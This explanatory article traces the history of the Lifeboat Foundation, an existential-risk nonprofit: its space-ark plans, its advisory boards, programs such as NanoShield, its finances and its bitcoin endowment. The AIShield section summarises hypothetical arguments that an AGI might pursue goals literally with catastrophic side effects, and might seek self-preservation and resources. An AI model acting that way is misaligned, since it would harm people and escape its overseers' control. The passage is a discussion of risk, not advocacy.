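# The Lifeboat Foundation: its growth in the 2000s and its low profile since

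## How the Lifeboat Foundation began and what it set out to do

The Lifeboat Foundation is a small American nonprofit in Gardnerville, Nevada, that says it exists to protect humanity from existential risks. Eric Klien, an internet entrepreneur, founded it in 2002 and still runs it as president. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning, which is a risk that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically cut its potential. Under this definition, a war that killed a hundred million people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

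In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom called even the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He thought humanity had probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from the remote chance of a species-destroying comet or asteroid. Most of the dangers that worried his readers were newer than that, and several did not exist yet.

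In 2002 interest in the subject was largely confined to small futurist groups. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, discussed it on the Extropians mailing list. The Foresight Institute promoted nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale, but worried about its misuse. Its co-founder Eric Drexler had warned in 1986 of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves and consume the living world as raw material. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence worked on "Friendly AI", its term for advanced AI designed to be safe and beneficial to people. The institute's name refers to the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Lifeboat and its first critics both came from these circles.

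### Eric Klien before Lifeboat

According to his biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* pages, Klien worked at a stock-analysis software company in 1986. By 1991 he had made enough in the stock market to retire to Las Vegas, and he spent part of 1992 working on a Libertarian's campaign for the state senate. Disgusted by what he regarded as election fraud, he then started the Atlantis Project, a plan for Oceania, an independent floating city in the Caribbean.

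Klien conceived the city in early 1993 with the architect Jim Albea, according to Gizmodo's *Ephemerisle is Waterworld with a More Realistic Budget*. Its constitution would have allowed almost anything short of physically hurting people against their will, according to Atlas Obscura's *The Dream of Building Floating Cities is Dragged Down by Reality*. The designers wanted to build on hollow concrete hexagons of three acres each. Subscribers to the cypherpunks mailing list discussed the plan in *Re: Atlantis Project/Oceania* (1994), and one calculated that a $500 million city for 1,000 people would cost $500,000 per person. Atlas Obscura reports an estimate of $1 billion for the city. The project folded in April 1994. Atlas Obscura attributes its end to technical problems and cost, while the project's website, quoted by Gizmodo, cited "lack of interest".

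Klien's other ventures did better. He sold his share of an online matchmaking service to Match.com, and in May 1995 he launched Colossus, a web hosting company he ran for ten years. He has also been a cryonicist since 1989. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Klien sat on an investment advisory board at Alcor, one of the main cryonics providers.

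### Arks in orbit

The attacks of September 11, 2001 turned Klien's attention to the risk of human extinction. He had concluded that technology was letting "ever smaller groups of people" do ever greater damage, and that nanotechnology would take this trend much further. Philippe van Nedervelde, who became the foundation's spokesperson, explained this reasoning in an interview on the foundation's blog (Lifeboat Foundation, 2007).

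The foundation had a website within six months of the attacks. On February 18, 2002, Dickey (2002) copied its home page to the Extropians list and asked what people thought. The foundation's stated goal was to save the human race from extinction. It expected extinction "later this century" because, by about 2020, one evil or clumsy person would be able to destroy all life on Earth. It put the odds at 25% for a laboratory accident, 25% for a malfunction in anti-terrorism systems and 50% for terrorism. These odds add up to 100%, so the foundation was treating extinction as certain, and the text Dickey posted gives no calculation for any of them.

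Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, answered about an hour later. He had wanted something similar for years, which he called "survival stations" (Yudkowsky, 2002). In his view, a refuge might help a small crew survive an engineered plague or a war fought with nanotechnology, but it would not help in dealing with an intelligence greater than ours. It would also cost an enormous amount for a small gain in the odds of survival. Yudkowsky thought the money would do more good spent directly on reaching the Singularity, unless yearly funding for that work ever approached $10 billion.

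Another subscriber, Samantha Atkins, objected that colonists would take every possible disaster with them. Sandberg (2002) disagreed, arguing that a colony and a defence on Earth are different kinds of protection, and that having both is more likely to prevent a total wipeout than having a slightly better version of either. But he doubted there was a market, because nobody was buying places in a disaster refuge, and by the time enough people were frightened, it would be nearly too late to build one.

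Klien laid out the plan in an August 2002 interview, Space N Stuff's *The Lifeboat Foundation*. The foundation would develop self-sustaining technology through the 2010s and, by 2018, launch a for-profit company to put the first "Ark" into orbit 248 miles up, with 1,000 permanent residents and room for 500 visitors. Lotteries and scholarships would keep places from going only to the rich, and security screening would keep out murderers. Each colony would write its own laws, which made the arks somewhat like Oceania.

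An ark that could never get spare parts from outside would need at least primitive nanotechnology to repair itself, and Klien expected others to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to develop it. The arks therefore could not be finished until the technology they were meant to guard against had begun to arrive. Asked whether they would come too late, Klien told Space N Stuff, "It will be a close call."

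Reactions outside futurist circles were mixed. In the MetaFilter thread *Space Colony* (2002), one commenter loved the idea but thought the project seemed like a scam. Another doubted that terrorists, or anything short of a massive meteor strike, could destroy the global ecosystem. If terrorism can kill millions but not everyone, the case for an ark is weaker, because the foundation had assigned half the odds to terrorism.

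A second interview, Space N Stuff's *Lifeboat Foundation* (2003), showed early signs of wider interests. Klien was encouraging people to lend spare computer time to a search for smallpox drugs, and was considering a grant for a contest to build small electromagnetic launchers. Two years later, the ark still defined the organisation to outsiders. Klien invited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson onto the advisory board in October 2005, but Aaronson declined. *Missing the boat* (Aaronson, 2005) described Lifeboat as a group that wanted a "space ark" as insurance against runaway nanorobots. Aaronson thought this "grey goo" risk was small, and that climate change and nuclear proliferation were more pressing. Aaronson also objected more generally that with events this improbable, nobody can tell whether a precaution lowers the danger or raises it, and joked that an ark might alert hostile aliens.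 The difficulty is real, and it applies to much of what Lifeboat later proposed.

### The mission in 2006

Klien sold Colossus that same month to work on the foundation full-time. A year later, the foundation described itself quite differently. Wikipedia's October 2006 *Lifeboat Foundation* entry said it aimed to help humanity survive existential risks and the misuse of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics or AI. It planned to do this by speeding up defensive technology, such as new vaccine techniques and protections against hostile nanotechnology. Space colonies had become the fallback "in case the other defensive strategies fail".

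Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the entry is weak evidence by itself, but much of it matches the wording of the Lifeboat Foundation's own *FAQ*. The undated *FAQ* complains that American officials had "recently" put the genome of the 1918 flu online. Scientists published the full sequence in October 2005, so the passage must be later than that.

In its FAQ, the foundation argued that nobody can usually stop a dangerous technology from advancing, so the best course is to make the defences advance faster. It favoured holding a technology back where feasible, which it called relinquishment. Its main example was the genome of a flu virus that had killed 20 to 50 million people. Because the means to recreate the virus were improving quickly, the foundation wanted such data kept off public government websites. It also backed the American programme that helped the former Soviet Union give up some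 of its weapons. It had no AI proposal of its own at this stage, but endorsed the Singularity Institute's work on Friendly AI.

The foundation also changed its view, or at least its emphasis, on the dangers of defensive technology. In February 2002 it attributed a quarter of its estimated odds of extinction to malfunctioning defences, giving the example of a software glitch in the nanotechnological shield that Drexler had proposed. By the time of the FAQ it was promoting a more elaborate shield of the same type. It conceded that a bug or a hacker could make the shield destructive, and that the shield's owners could use it to oppress people, but it no longer estimated the odds.

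The foundation had since quantified its case for colonies, saying in its FAQ that Earth would need security "six million times as strict" as a colony's to have the same chance of survival. The figure appears to be the ratio of six billion people to the thousand aboard an ark. If each person has the same small chance of destroying everything, a smaller population is proportionally safer. This reasoning leaves out how much easier a sealed habitat is to destroy than a planet. The foundation partly addressed this by proposing several colonies, so that the failure of one would not doom the others. *Ark I*, by Dickey, Doehring and Globus, kept the orbital design as one of the foundation's many programs, for disasters that make Earth uninhabitable.

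The foundation took its ethical argument from Bostrom. Utilitarians believe the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally, including people not yet born. If humanity survives, future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, and extinction would prevent all of their lives as well as end ours. Even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction therefore has an enormous expected value. If the future could hold ten quadrillion lives (10^16), for example, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than the world's present population. In a passage quoted in the Wikipedia entry, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could reduce their whole doctrine to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

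People who give less weight to those who do not yet exist will resist this argument. The larger problem for Lifeboat is that the argument gives a strong reason to put preventing extinction above other goals but doesn't show which projects would help. Yudkowsky shared the goal in 2002 but still thought an ark was a poor way to spend the money. Aaronson's doubt about whether a given precaution helps at all is also compatible with Bostrom's arithmetic. The foundation therefore needed separate reasons for the particular projects on its list.

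The same Wikipedia entry names four officers. Klien was president, and Van Nedervelde was International Evangelist, a title later changed to International Spokesperson. Michael Anissimov, a futurist blogger, was Fundraising Director. Michael Vassar, who later became president of the Singularity Institute, was Director of Long-term Strategy. Van Nedervelde had represented the Foresight Institute in Europe since 1997, according to his entry in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* pages. He had advised the Extropy Institute, the transhumanist organisation behind the Extropians list, according to The Space Show's *Philippe Van Nedervelde*. The foundation was recruiting from the same circles that had scrutinised its home page in 2002. It had also gathered an advisory board of more than 200 people.

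### The "Religion of Science" essay

On August 13, 2007, Klien published a guest essay titled "Religion of Science" on Atlas Shrugs, the blog of the political commentator Pamela Geller. He argued that technological civilisations destroy themselves. From the "Law of Accelerating Returns", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technological progress keeps speeding up, he concluded that the religion of science would soon be capable of "mass human sacrifice". He wrote that no civilisation anywhere had survived it so far, and proposed building self-sustaining colonies in space and elsewhere so that "at least SOME people" would live.

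He turned for support to the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Its premise is that you should expect to be fairly typical among all the humans who will ever live, rather than one of the first. If humanity were going to last for millions of years and number in the trillions, everyone alive today would be among the first. That would be unlikely under the premise, so our position is evidence that humanity will end much sooner.

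Philosophers still dispute this argument. *The Doomsday Calculation* (Poundstone, 2019) quotes Bostrom's verdict that it "does not fail for any trivial reason". But Klien drew conclusions from it that it cannot support. He used it to conclude that Earth must have the most advanced civilisation that we could possibly know about, and took this as a sign that the others had perished. The usual version concerns how many humans there will be, not what kills them, so it cannot single out science. It also counts against Klien's own remedy, because if humanity escaped into space and multiplied there, we would be unusually early humans, which is improbable according to the argument.

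In the passage that critics took up in 2011, Klien wrote that he had developed Lifeboat with "a Trojan Horse meme", wrapping its goals in the language of the religion he was attacking. His example was the opening of the mission statement, which dedicates the foundation to "encouraging scientific advancements". He hoped this wording would attract enough resources to save some people. At least one later reader doubted that Klien had written these lines, since another 2007 article on Geller's blog has him discussing the "Religion of Science" without them. Geller maintained that Klien had written them.

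If Klien wrote the lines, then the founder and president was admitting that he chose part of the mission statement to appeal to people whose outlook he rejected. A scientist who joined the board because of that opening phrase would have had reason to feel misled. But the colonies were never a secret. They were the whole plan in 2002 and were still in the mission statement in 2006. The hostility wasn't new either. In August 2002, Klien had told Space N Stuff that people who "worship at the altar of science" wrongly expected future advances to cure all the world's problems. The essay does change the priorities, making colonies the main goal, whereas the mission statement puts defensive technology first and treats colonies as a last resort.

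The essay is much harder to read as the organisation's view, because the foundation's blog carried a post with nearly opposite priorities that same month. Lifeboat Foundation's *Looking Human Extinction in the Face* (2007) called for existential risk research to receive hundreds of millions of dollars, as climate research did, and advised a group with Lifeboat's modest means to ignore any risk it could not affect. It dismissed particle accelerator accidents because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at far higher energies for four billion years without harm. Yet the foundation's 2002 home page had listed such accidents, and the *Ark I* report names them among the disasters that would justify an ark. The post also gave terrorism low priority because terrorists have political goals "that require someone to be alive", although Klien had started the foundation on the opposite assumption.

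## The advisory boards and the protection programs

After 2006 the foundation's most visible activity was recruiting advisers. An advisory board member is anyone the foundation lists on its website as an unpaid adviser, and being listed is not evidence that the person did any work. The foundation sorts members into subboards by subject and credits them with its programs, most of which address a particular kind of catastrophe.

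### Counting the members

The board reached 200 members in September 2006, when the author Howard Bloom joined, according to an announcement copied by Singularity Blog (2006). A month later, Wikipedia gave the total as 221. The foundation marked later milestones with press releases. It named Martine Rothblatt, founder of the drug company United Therapeutics, as its 500th member on January 10, 2008. According to the foundation, the law professor John McGinnis became the 1,500th on August 27, 2011. Three months later, it announced Stephen Wolfram, creator of the software Mathematica, as the 1,600th.

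| Date | Members | Subboards | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 200 | 23 | 21 |
| October 2006 | 221 | – | – |
| January 10, 2008 | 500 | 27 | 24 |
| August 27, 2011 | 1,500 | 38 | 26 |
| November 27, 2011 | 1,600 | 38 | 26 |
| After March 2024 | more than 3,000 | – | – |

The last figure comes from the Lifeboat Foundation's *Eric Klien*, an undated biography. It places the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on a memorial board, so its current wording must date from after his death in March 2024. It is unclear when the foundation first claimed 3,000 members.

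From October 2006 to November 2011 the board gained about 23 members a month. The pace rose from about 19 a month up to January 2008 to 33 a month in the last three months. If the total was close to 3,000 in early 2024, the average after 2011 was nine or ten a month. The total may have been higher, since it was given as "more than 3,000", but the board would have needed about 5,000 members by then to keep up its earlier pace.

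The total is also a poor measure of how many people advise the foundation now. Klien's biography lists five Nobel laureates on the boards: Wole Soyinka, Richard Roberts, Eric Maskin, Kahneman and Clive Granger. Kahneman and Granger are dead. If the foundation counts members the same way, the total includes people who have died.

Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 physics prize, is not among the five. He was on the list in March and October 2006, but when the Lifeboat Foundation welcomed Maskin on October 28, 2007, it named only Granger and Soyinka as fellow laureates. Wilczek was alive, so he had not been moved to the memorial board, and the reason for his absence remains unknown. The foundation publicised arrivals much more than departures, and outsiders could easily lose track. An April 2013 version of the Wikipedia entry credited the boards with 13 laureates, a figure that an editor had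 tagged as failing verification.

### Joining the board

Joining took little effort. Klien sent invitations by email, sometimes without knowing whether the recipient shared the foundation's concerns. Aaronson was "honored (and surprised)" to be invited, but declined. The philosopher Christian Munthe joined by invitation as an expert on ethics, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Christian Munthe joins the scientific advisory board of The Lifeboat Foundation*.

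By October 2013, the Lifeboat Foundation was inviting readers to email it to nominate themselves or others for its New Money Systems Board. The board already had over 100 members, including Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum a few weeks later.

The foundation said it was expanding because "the larger the board, the more we can accomplish". As evidence, it said its Space Settlement Board had needed more than 250 members before it could get a proposal accepted by NASA. It did not identify the proposal or explain why a smaller board would not have been enough. Its own figures give the claim little support, since membership grew eightfold between September 2006 and November 2011 while the number of programs rose from 21 to 26.

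The existing members were clearly part of the attraction, so the board could keep growing whether or not it produced anything. The science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer announced joining in a blog post, *Scientific Advisory Board* (2006), that began with the famous names already there, including "two -- count 'em, two -- Nobel Laureates". The Gothenburg notice mentioned the philosophers Peter Singer and J.J.C. Smart. The press release about Rebecca Costa's appointment, *Renown Sociobiologist and Futurist, Rebecca D. Costa, Joins Lifeboat Foundation Advisory Board* (2018), mentioned Ray Kurzweil and several laureates.

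Employers also publicized appointments. Elon University's *Janna Anderson named to Lifeboat Foundation advisory board* repeated the foundation's mission statement almost word for word, as Gothenburg's notice did. The foundation announced new members on its front page and was still doing so on January 1, 2025, when it introduced a psychiatrist as the latest member of its Psychology Board. The previous day's recruit had joined two boards, so adding up the subboards would count some people twice.

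### The case for a think tank

The foundation argued that most organisations' advisory boards are too small to do more than advise, but that its own was a "world-class think tank" that also acted. In the Wolfram announcement, it credited members with developing programs, writing reports and blog posts, giving money, making videos, organising events, and commenting on subjects ranging from web design to grant proposals.

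This argument has some merit. A problem like extinction involves many disciplines, and the 38 subboards ranged from particle physics and counterterrorism to diplomacy, though some had only a loose connection to the subject. According to the foundation's descriptions, which the wiki SourceWatch copied in July 2013, the Religion/Spirituality Board looked for "common survival strategies" in the relation between religion and existential risk. Most members also would not need to be active. If one in a hundred did serious work, a board of 3,000 would provide thirty volunteers.

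Some members did do such work. James Blodgett, a statistician, chaired the foundation's Grantsmanship Committee and was the main author of its bid for the 100 Year Starship, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *James Blodgett, M.A, M.B.A., M.S*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the 100 Year Starship competition to found an organisation that would work towards interstellar travel. A group led by the former astronaut Mae Jemison won the award.

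Sonia Arrison, a writer on the board, saw a looser arrangement, describing the foundation to the New York Times in 2010 as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things".

The mailing list for all board members, the only place where all the disciplines can meet, also seems to be used more for announcements than for discussion. In late November 2025 it held 40 conversations, and the latest 30 went back to July 2019, or about one every two and a half months. One futurist had started 11 of those 30. Most of the 30 were notices of members' own books, webinars and conferences. A few drew real discussion, including a thread about AI and evolution with 22 messages. Many subboards have their own lists, so members may have worked together elsewhere.

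### Shields and preservers

The foundation announced its first four programs, BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats, on August 17, 2006, with 11 more planned, according to KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006). Philippe Van Nedervelde, then the foundation's Chief Evangelist, said that governments and companies "only think short term" and that somebody had to worry about the long term. By September, the foundation had 21 programs.

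The foundation calls a program a shield if it is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and a preserver if it is meant to help civilisation survive one or to keep its knowledge. SeedPreserver, for example, would store seeds in a safe place. The foundation did not apply the names strictly, since SecurityPreserver is a program for preventing attacks by detecting early signs of them.

The programs were mostly written proposals. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AntimatterShield* begins by explaining Einstein's E=mc² and invites readers to send suggestions. Rothblatt, Tandy and Van Nedervelde's *PersonalityPreserver* lists ways to preserve a person, including freezing, uploading the mind to a computer, and travelling so fast that less time passes for the traveller than for everyone else.

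In several areas the foundation endorsed other people's work. For asteroids, its FAQ supported Pan-STARRS, a $50 million telescope survey led by one of its board members, and a B612 Foundation plan to alter an asteroid's orbit by 2015. For climate change, it supported a project that monitored glaciers with sensors. It had no way to stop an antimatter bomb, so it proposed colonies elsewhere. Under the name BioShield, it called for a $100 billion program to develop defences against viruses, a sum only governments could have paid.

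The foundation did not necessarily have the means to carry out the programs it announced. It acknowledged in a blog post, *Risks Not Worth Worrying About* (2007), that acting against every existential risk "simply isn't realistic", but five months later it had 24 programs. Still, endorsing good projects is a reasonable role for a small charity, and a written proposal can influence people with more money.

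### A backup on the Moon

The foundation also grew by absorbing the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, which the writer William E. Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro had founded to create a backup of human civilisation away from Earth. They wanted a permanent archive of the sciences and arts, with people who could resettle the planet after a disaster. The merger is usually dated to 2007, and Centauri Dreams' *Darwin and Luna* (2007) already described the alliance as part of Lifeboat on February 2 of that year.

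That day Burrows argued in the Wall Street Journal that the main reason to build a colony on the Moon was humanity's survival, ahead of adventure or mining. The alliance suited Lifeboat because it combined an interest in colonies with the aim of preserving knowledge. An archive is a more modest goal than an ark because records do not need air or food, but they are useful only if someone is left to read them. An archive without a colony therefore protects against the collapse of civilisation but not against extinction. The merger gave Lifeboat a well-developed idea and a respected advocate, but no lunar archive followed.

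### NanoShield

NanoShield was among the foundation's most developed programs. Michael Vassar and the nanotechnology researcher Robert A. Freitas Jr. wrote it in 2006. It addresses grey goo, which Freitas calls "ecophagy". He had made a first attempt to quantify this danger in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000).

The foundation worried more about somebody releasing the self-copying machines on purpose than about their escaping by accident. In its FAQ, it accepted that engineers could easily design manufacturing systems that would not run amok. But it pointed out that people had written thousands of destructive computer viruses for no gain, and concluded that once the technology existed, "a hobbyist might destroy the world". It thought advanced nanotechnology might arrive by 2020.

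The proposed defence would work like an immune system. Sensors spread around the world would detect dangerous machines, and other devices would destroy them. Drexler's earlier shield had only "specific" responses, which target a particular invader. NanoShield added "non-specific" ones, which act against invaders in general and so might slow a machine nobody had seen before.

The foundation acknowledged in *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) that none of this was close to being built. Van Nedervelde said the foundation would not soon be paying for orbiting lasers or huge curtains of "utility fog", a hypothetical swarm of tiny linked robots. The fund's first goal was a theoretical study by Freitas of whether the feared machines could reproduce at all.

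In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, Freitas started from the chemistry of building diamond one atom at a time. The calculations suggested that this works very reliably at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, some steps might produce the wrong bonds. A finished machine can carry spare parts, but each atom in a machine under construction depends on the ones placed before it, so a single mistake may ruin the new machine. A microscopic replicator would also have no room for backup production lines or for checking every step, and it would stop multiplying if it made enough mistakes.

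Small differences in reliability matter greatly here. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy takes a billion steps and any error is fatal. If errors averaged one per billion steps, about 37% of copies would succeed, but at one per hundred million steps, only about 1 in 22,000 would.

A positive result would have been good news, and the budget was only $30,000. Useful nanotechnology could still have gone ahead, because a desktop factory could refrigerate the space where it placed atoms. But the result would have covered only diamond-based machines. The foundation's FAQ also warned of "green goo" made from engineered biological parts, and living things reproduce at room temperature.

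KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation signs 500th member of scientific advisory board* (2008) reported that the foundation had earmarked funds for the study. Freitas told the site that several reactions were "very near the limit of adequate reliability at room temperature". It is unclear whether he completed the study. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, later wrote in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that it was highly uncertain whether anyone could make such replicators, and that cheap mass production of new weapons was a likely danger of the technology.

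The foundation had planned to revise NanoShield in light of Freitas's results. In January 2026 its front page listed the program as version 0.90.2.13, and by software convention a number below 1.0 marks unfinished work. The opening paragraph still called Bill Frist the majority leader of the US Senate, though he had left the Senate in January 2007.

### AIShield

The foundation's AI program came later than NanoShield and was still only planned in October 2006. The current version, *AIShield* by Bach, Berleant and Potapov, mentions Elon Musk's worries about AI and calls the Singularity Institute by the name it adopted in 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so at least part of it was written in 2013 or later.

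Bach and colleagues hold that the best defence against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI, and they support MIRI's proposal for it. They add that builders should give an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can, enough empathy to "feel our pain and share our hopes". They doubt that the first AGI will be friendly, because it might become self-aware by accident, perhaps on the internet. They therefore recommend checking advanced systems for signs of self-awareness and granting AGIs equal rights. Otherwise, they argue, AGIs will be less inclined to respect our rights once they surpass us. They also recommend treating farm animals better, to set an example.

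The strongest part of the program concerns unintended consequences. An AGI told to eradicate malaria might do so by killing all mammals. Fixing such mistakes would not be enough, because a machine that did exactly what people asked could still fail to do what they wanted. An AGI built by Plato might have imposed his ideal society forever. Almost any goal would also give an AGI reasons to preserve itself and gather resources, which would make it dangerous unless its goals matched ours.

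The arguments are not entirely consistent. Bach and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume that an AGI would have human psychology, and describe human emotions as "pointless and dangerous features" in a machine. Yet the case for equal rights assumes that an AGI would repay good treatment as a person might, and empathy is also an emotional capacity. They call unintended consequences the most important risk and say that too little research addresses it, but elsewhere they say that the main focus should now be on people who deliberately give AGIs evil goals, because Musk and others are already drawing attention to rogue machines. The inconsistencies may have arisen because several authors added material over the years, but nobody reconciled them.

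The program offers debate and, by its own account, solves little. On guarding against hostile machines, its text reads "we don't know how to do it". It deliberately gives no probabilities for the dangers, whereas the foundation gave confident odds in 2002.

In April 2015 the Lifeboat Foundation launched a prototype called Interactive Friendly AI, complaining that most research in the area "just produces papers" and fails to interest the public. It invited scientists to contribute software engines that users could switch on and off to compare approaches, and planned datasets to show that a peaceful world is better than a violent one. In January 2025 the foundation was still asking for money on its front page to "begin the early steps in constructing an AIShield".

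### What the programs delivered

The foundation's programs had some modest achievements that were useful for a group of its size. According to its blog, it held a day-long seminar on global catastrophic risks at the Computer History Museum in California on November 14, 2008, in partnership with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.

In December 2011, less than three weeks after Wolfram became the 1,600th member, the journalist Ashlee Vance profiled the foundation in Bloomberg Businessweek. The foundation had been announcing programs for more than five years, but Vance found it "unclear how far along any of these projects is". Members may have been doing work that an outsider could not see.

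The front page in January 2026 listed 12 current programs. One of them, LifePreserver, credited the molecular biologist María Blasco and offered practical advice on ageing, which may help individuals but has little to do with preventing extinction. Other entries were out of date. The AsteroidShield summary mentioned NASA's 2020 deadline for finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres, but not that NASA had missed it. The Space Habitats entry expressed support for Bigelow Aerospace, which had laid off all its staff in 2020.

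## Online activity and money from 2010 to 2026

The foundation's program pages went out of date, but it still posted news on its website every day, promoted its members' books and lectures, gave awards and raised money. Sonia Arrison's 2010 description of the foundation as "basically a Website" also fits the next fifteen years fairly well.

### The blog

In a December 2025 summary of its activities, the Lifeboat Foundation said it had written nearly 150,000 educational blog posts. The blog was running by August 2007, so the total averages about 22 posts a day for more than eighteen years. Writing that many original posts would require the staff of a newsroom, and most of them appear to be reposted news.

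Genevieve Klien, the Lifeboat Foundation's social media expert, has written 19,996 posts, about 13% of the total, according to her author page on the foundation's website. The recent ones are nearly all headlines about other people's work, such as a gel that delivers insulin through the skin. A few bear on the foundation's mission, including one about a test at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, related to deflecting asteroids with nuclear explosions. Others cover a light rail line, roadworks near Lake Travis and several new data centres around Austin, Texas, where Eric Klien now lives.

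The blog has also carried original writing, including the 2007 posts that argued about which risks deserved attention, and board members may still post their own essays. A steady selection of science news can be useful to readers, and the foundation says Google News accepts the blog as an official source. But the number of posts is a very poor measure of how much work the foundation has done on existential risk.

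### Books, awards and a glider

The foundation's best-known book is *Visions of the Future* (2015), an anthology of science fiction and essays on subjects such as AI, life extension and faster-than-light travel. The Financial Times reviewed it in January 2016. The last edition had 730 pages. In December 2025 the foundation was finishing a third edition and had started a second volume because it had run out of space.

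The foundation also publishes papers and reports by its members. In one report, the science fiction writer David Brin suggests moving the Earth to a wider orbit, because the Sun is getting hotter and will overheat the planet within one or two hundred million years. Another is a guide to cryonics for social workers and carers. One member, Ahmed Bouzid, wrote six of the seven new papers in the December 2025 summary, on subjects from mass surveillance to the failings of ChatGPT. The work is original, but members seem to write about whatever interests them, and much of it has little to do with preventing a catastrophe this century.

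Every year the foundation gives its Guardian Award to people it credits with helping to protect humanity from existential risks. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, and the futurist Jerome C. Glenn received it in 2022, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and the inventor Steve Mann in 2024. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for research on neural networks he had done decades earlier, and the foundation applauded the Nobel committee's "good judgement". In 2013 the foundation also awarded a $1,000 prize for science fiction about interstellar travel.

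In 2018 the foundation gave a grant to Teachers in Space, a group that arranges flights for classroom experiments, to fly three experiments on Perlan II, a glider designed to reach the stratosphere. The flights took place at Minden, Nevada, a few miles from Gardnerville, and the foundation called them a big success. It also gave seed money to *Goodnight Moon Base*, a picture book meant to make children want to live on the Moon. Both projects promote interest in space, but neither comes close to building an ark.

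### Events where members spoke

In the same summary, the foundation said it had supported "countless conferences" in 2025, and it listed 30 events. For most of them, it said only that "our" members spoke, took part or helped to organise. It described its own role in just three. It cooperated with the Millennium Project, a futures research network, on World Futures Day, and it offered free tickets to two other events.

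The Lifeboat Foundation may have publicised the other events without saying so, but a board member's talk at a meeting of the Portuguese Society of Immunology would presumably have gone ahead without it. At least eight of the events were about ageing and longevity. Others covered fuzzy logic, blood cancers and the search for life on other planets, and none had existential risk in its title.

### A small budget

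By December 2011 the foundation had raised more than $500,000, according to Ashlee Vance's profile in Bloomberg Businessweek. The sum included contributions from companies that match their employees' gifts. It averages a little more than $50,000 a year over nearly ten years. Vance reported that most of the money had gone to "supporting conferences and publishing papers".

An outside reader of the foundation's Form 990s, the yearly returns that tax-exempt organisations file in the United States, found budgets of about $50,000 a year in 2007, 2008 and 2009, with a lot of spending on publishing but no explanation of what the foundation had published. The same reader reported that in 2010 the foundation received $36,000 in donations and spent $25,000 on independent contractors, $6,500 on rent and only about $100 on printing. Its listed accomplishments for that year included $4,000 of work on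 its website and $600 of educational videos.

In 2011, again by this reader's account, revenue was about $50,200 and the foundation paid Klien about $29,800, or 59% of it. The pay was modest, at about $9.50 an hour, if he worked the same 60 hours a week that he had listed as unpaid on the 2010 return. The foundation had about $20,000 of that year's revenue left for everything else, which would not have covered Robert Freitas's $30,000 nanotechnology study.

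### The bitcoin endowment

In March 2013 the foundation began to build an endowment in bitcoin, a digital currency that no government issues. The immediate cause was the banking crisis in Cyprus, where an international rescue plan involved taking money from bank deposits. The foundation's *Bitcoin Endowment Fund* page also argues that government money steadily loses value, and that payment companies shut out people in dozens of poor countries. The foundation wanted to start a trend of charities holding bitcoins instead of spending them, so that their resources would grow as the price rose.

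On March 20 the Lifeboat Foundation (2013) announced that Brian Cartmell, an internet entrepreneur on its board, would match the next 500 bitcoins that other people donated. It reported a fund total of almost $40,000. Donations and pledges had reached $72,000 by April 2. Gioia (2013) wrote in a business newsletter that the fund had quickly passed its first goal of $80,000 and stood at $114,310. Gioia expected other charities to follow the foundation's example.

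On September 21, the foundation said in *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars* (2013) that the fund had "soared" thanks to Cartmell's pledge. It gave the same explanation on November 22 in *World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013). Both announcements said Cartmell was still going to match the next 500 bitcoins.

The fund looks different when measured in bitcoins. In late 2013, a member of a forum for peercoin, another digital currency, copied the foundation's own tally. *LifeBoat Foundation Now accepting Peercoin Donations* lists 736.27 bitcoins "including pledges", valued at $741.01 each. Dividing the reported value by the approximate market price gives a rough number of coins for the earlier dates.

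| Date in 2013 | Reported value | Price of one bitcoin | Number of bitcoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | almost $40,000 | about $60 | about 650 |
| April 2 | $72,000 | about $110 | about 650 |
| September 21 | nearly $100,000 | about $130 | about 750 |
| Late 2013 | about $545,600 | $741.01 | 736 |

The number of coins barely changed, so the rise from $40,000 to more than $500,000 came almost entirely from the rising price of bitcoin. The first row also suggests that the foundation was counting Cartmell's 500 coins from the beginning, since it launched the fund only after the Cyprus crisis broke out and could hardly have collected 650 bitcoins from other people in a few days.

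It is unclear whether Cartmell had handed over the 500 bitcoins. If they were only a promise to match other gifts, the foundation had received about 236 bitcoins by late 2013, worth some $175,000, and needed another 264 before he owed the full amount. If he had already given 500 and was offering 500 more, the foundation could have received nearly all of the total. The foundation always called the 500 a pledge, which suggests it was only a promise, but the cryptocurrency news site Protos later described it as a donation that started the fund.

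The foundation had few definite plans for spending the fund. It said that once it had matched the pledge, it would be interested in paying for cryptography projects, because a government with total surveillance could threaten humanity's existence. It also asked the public for ideas on how to spend the fund, which seems inconsistent with its plan to hold the money.

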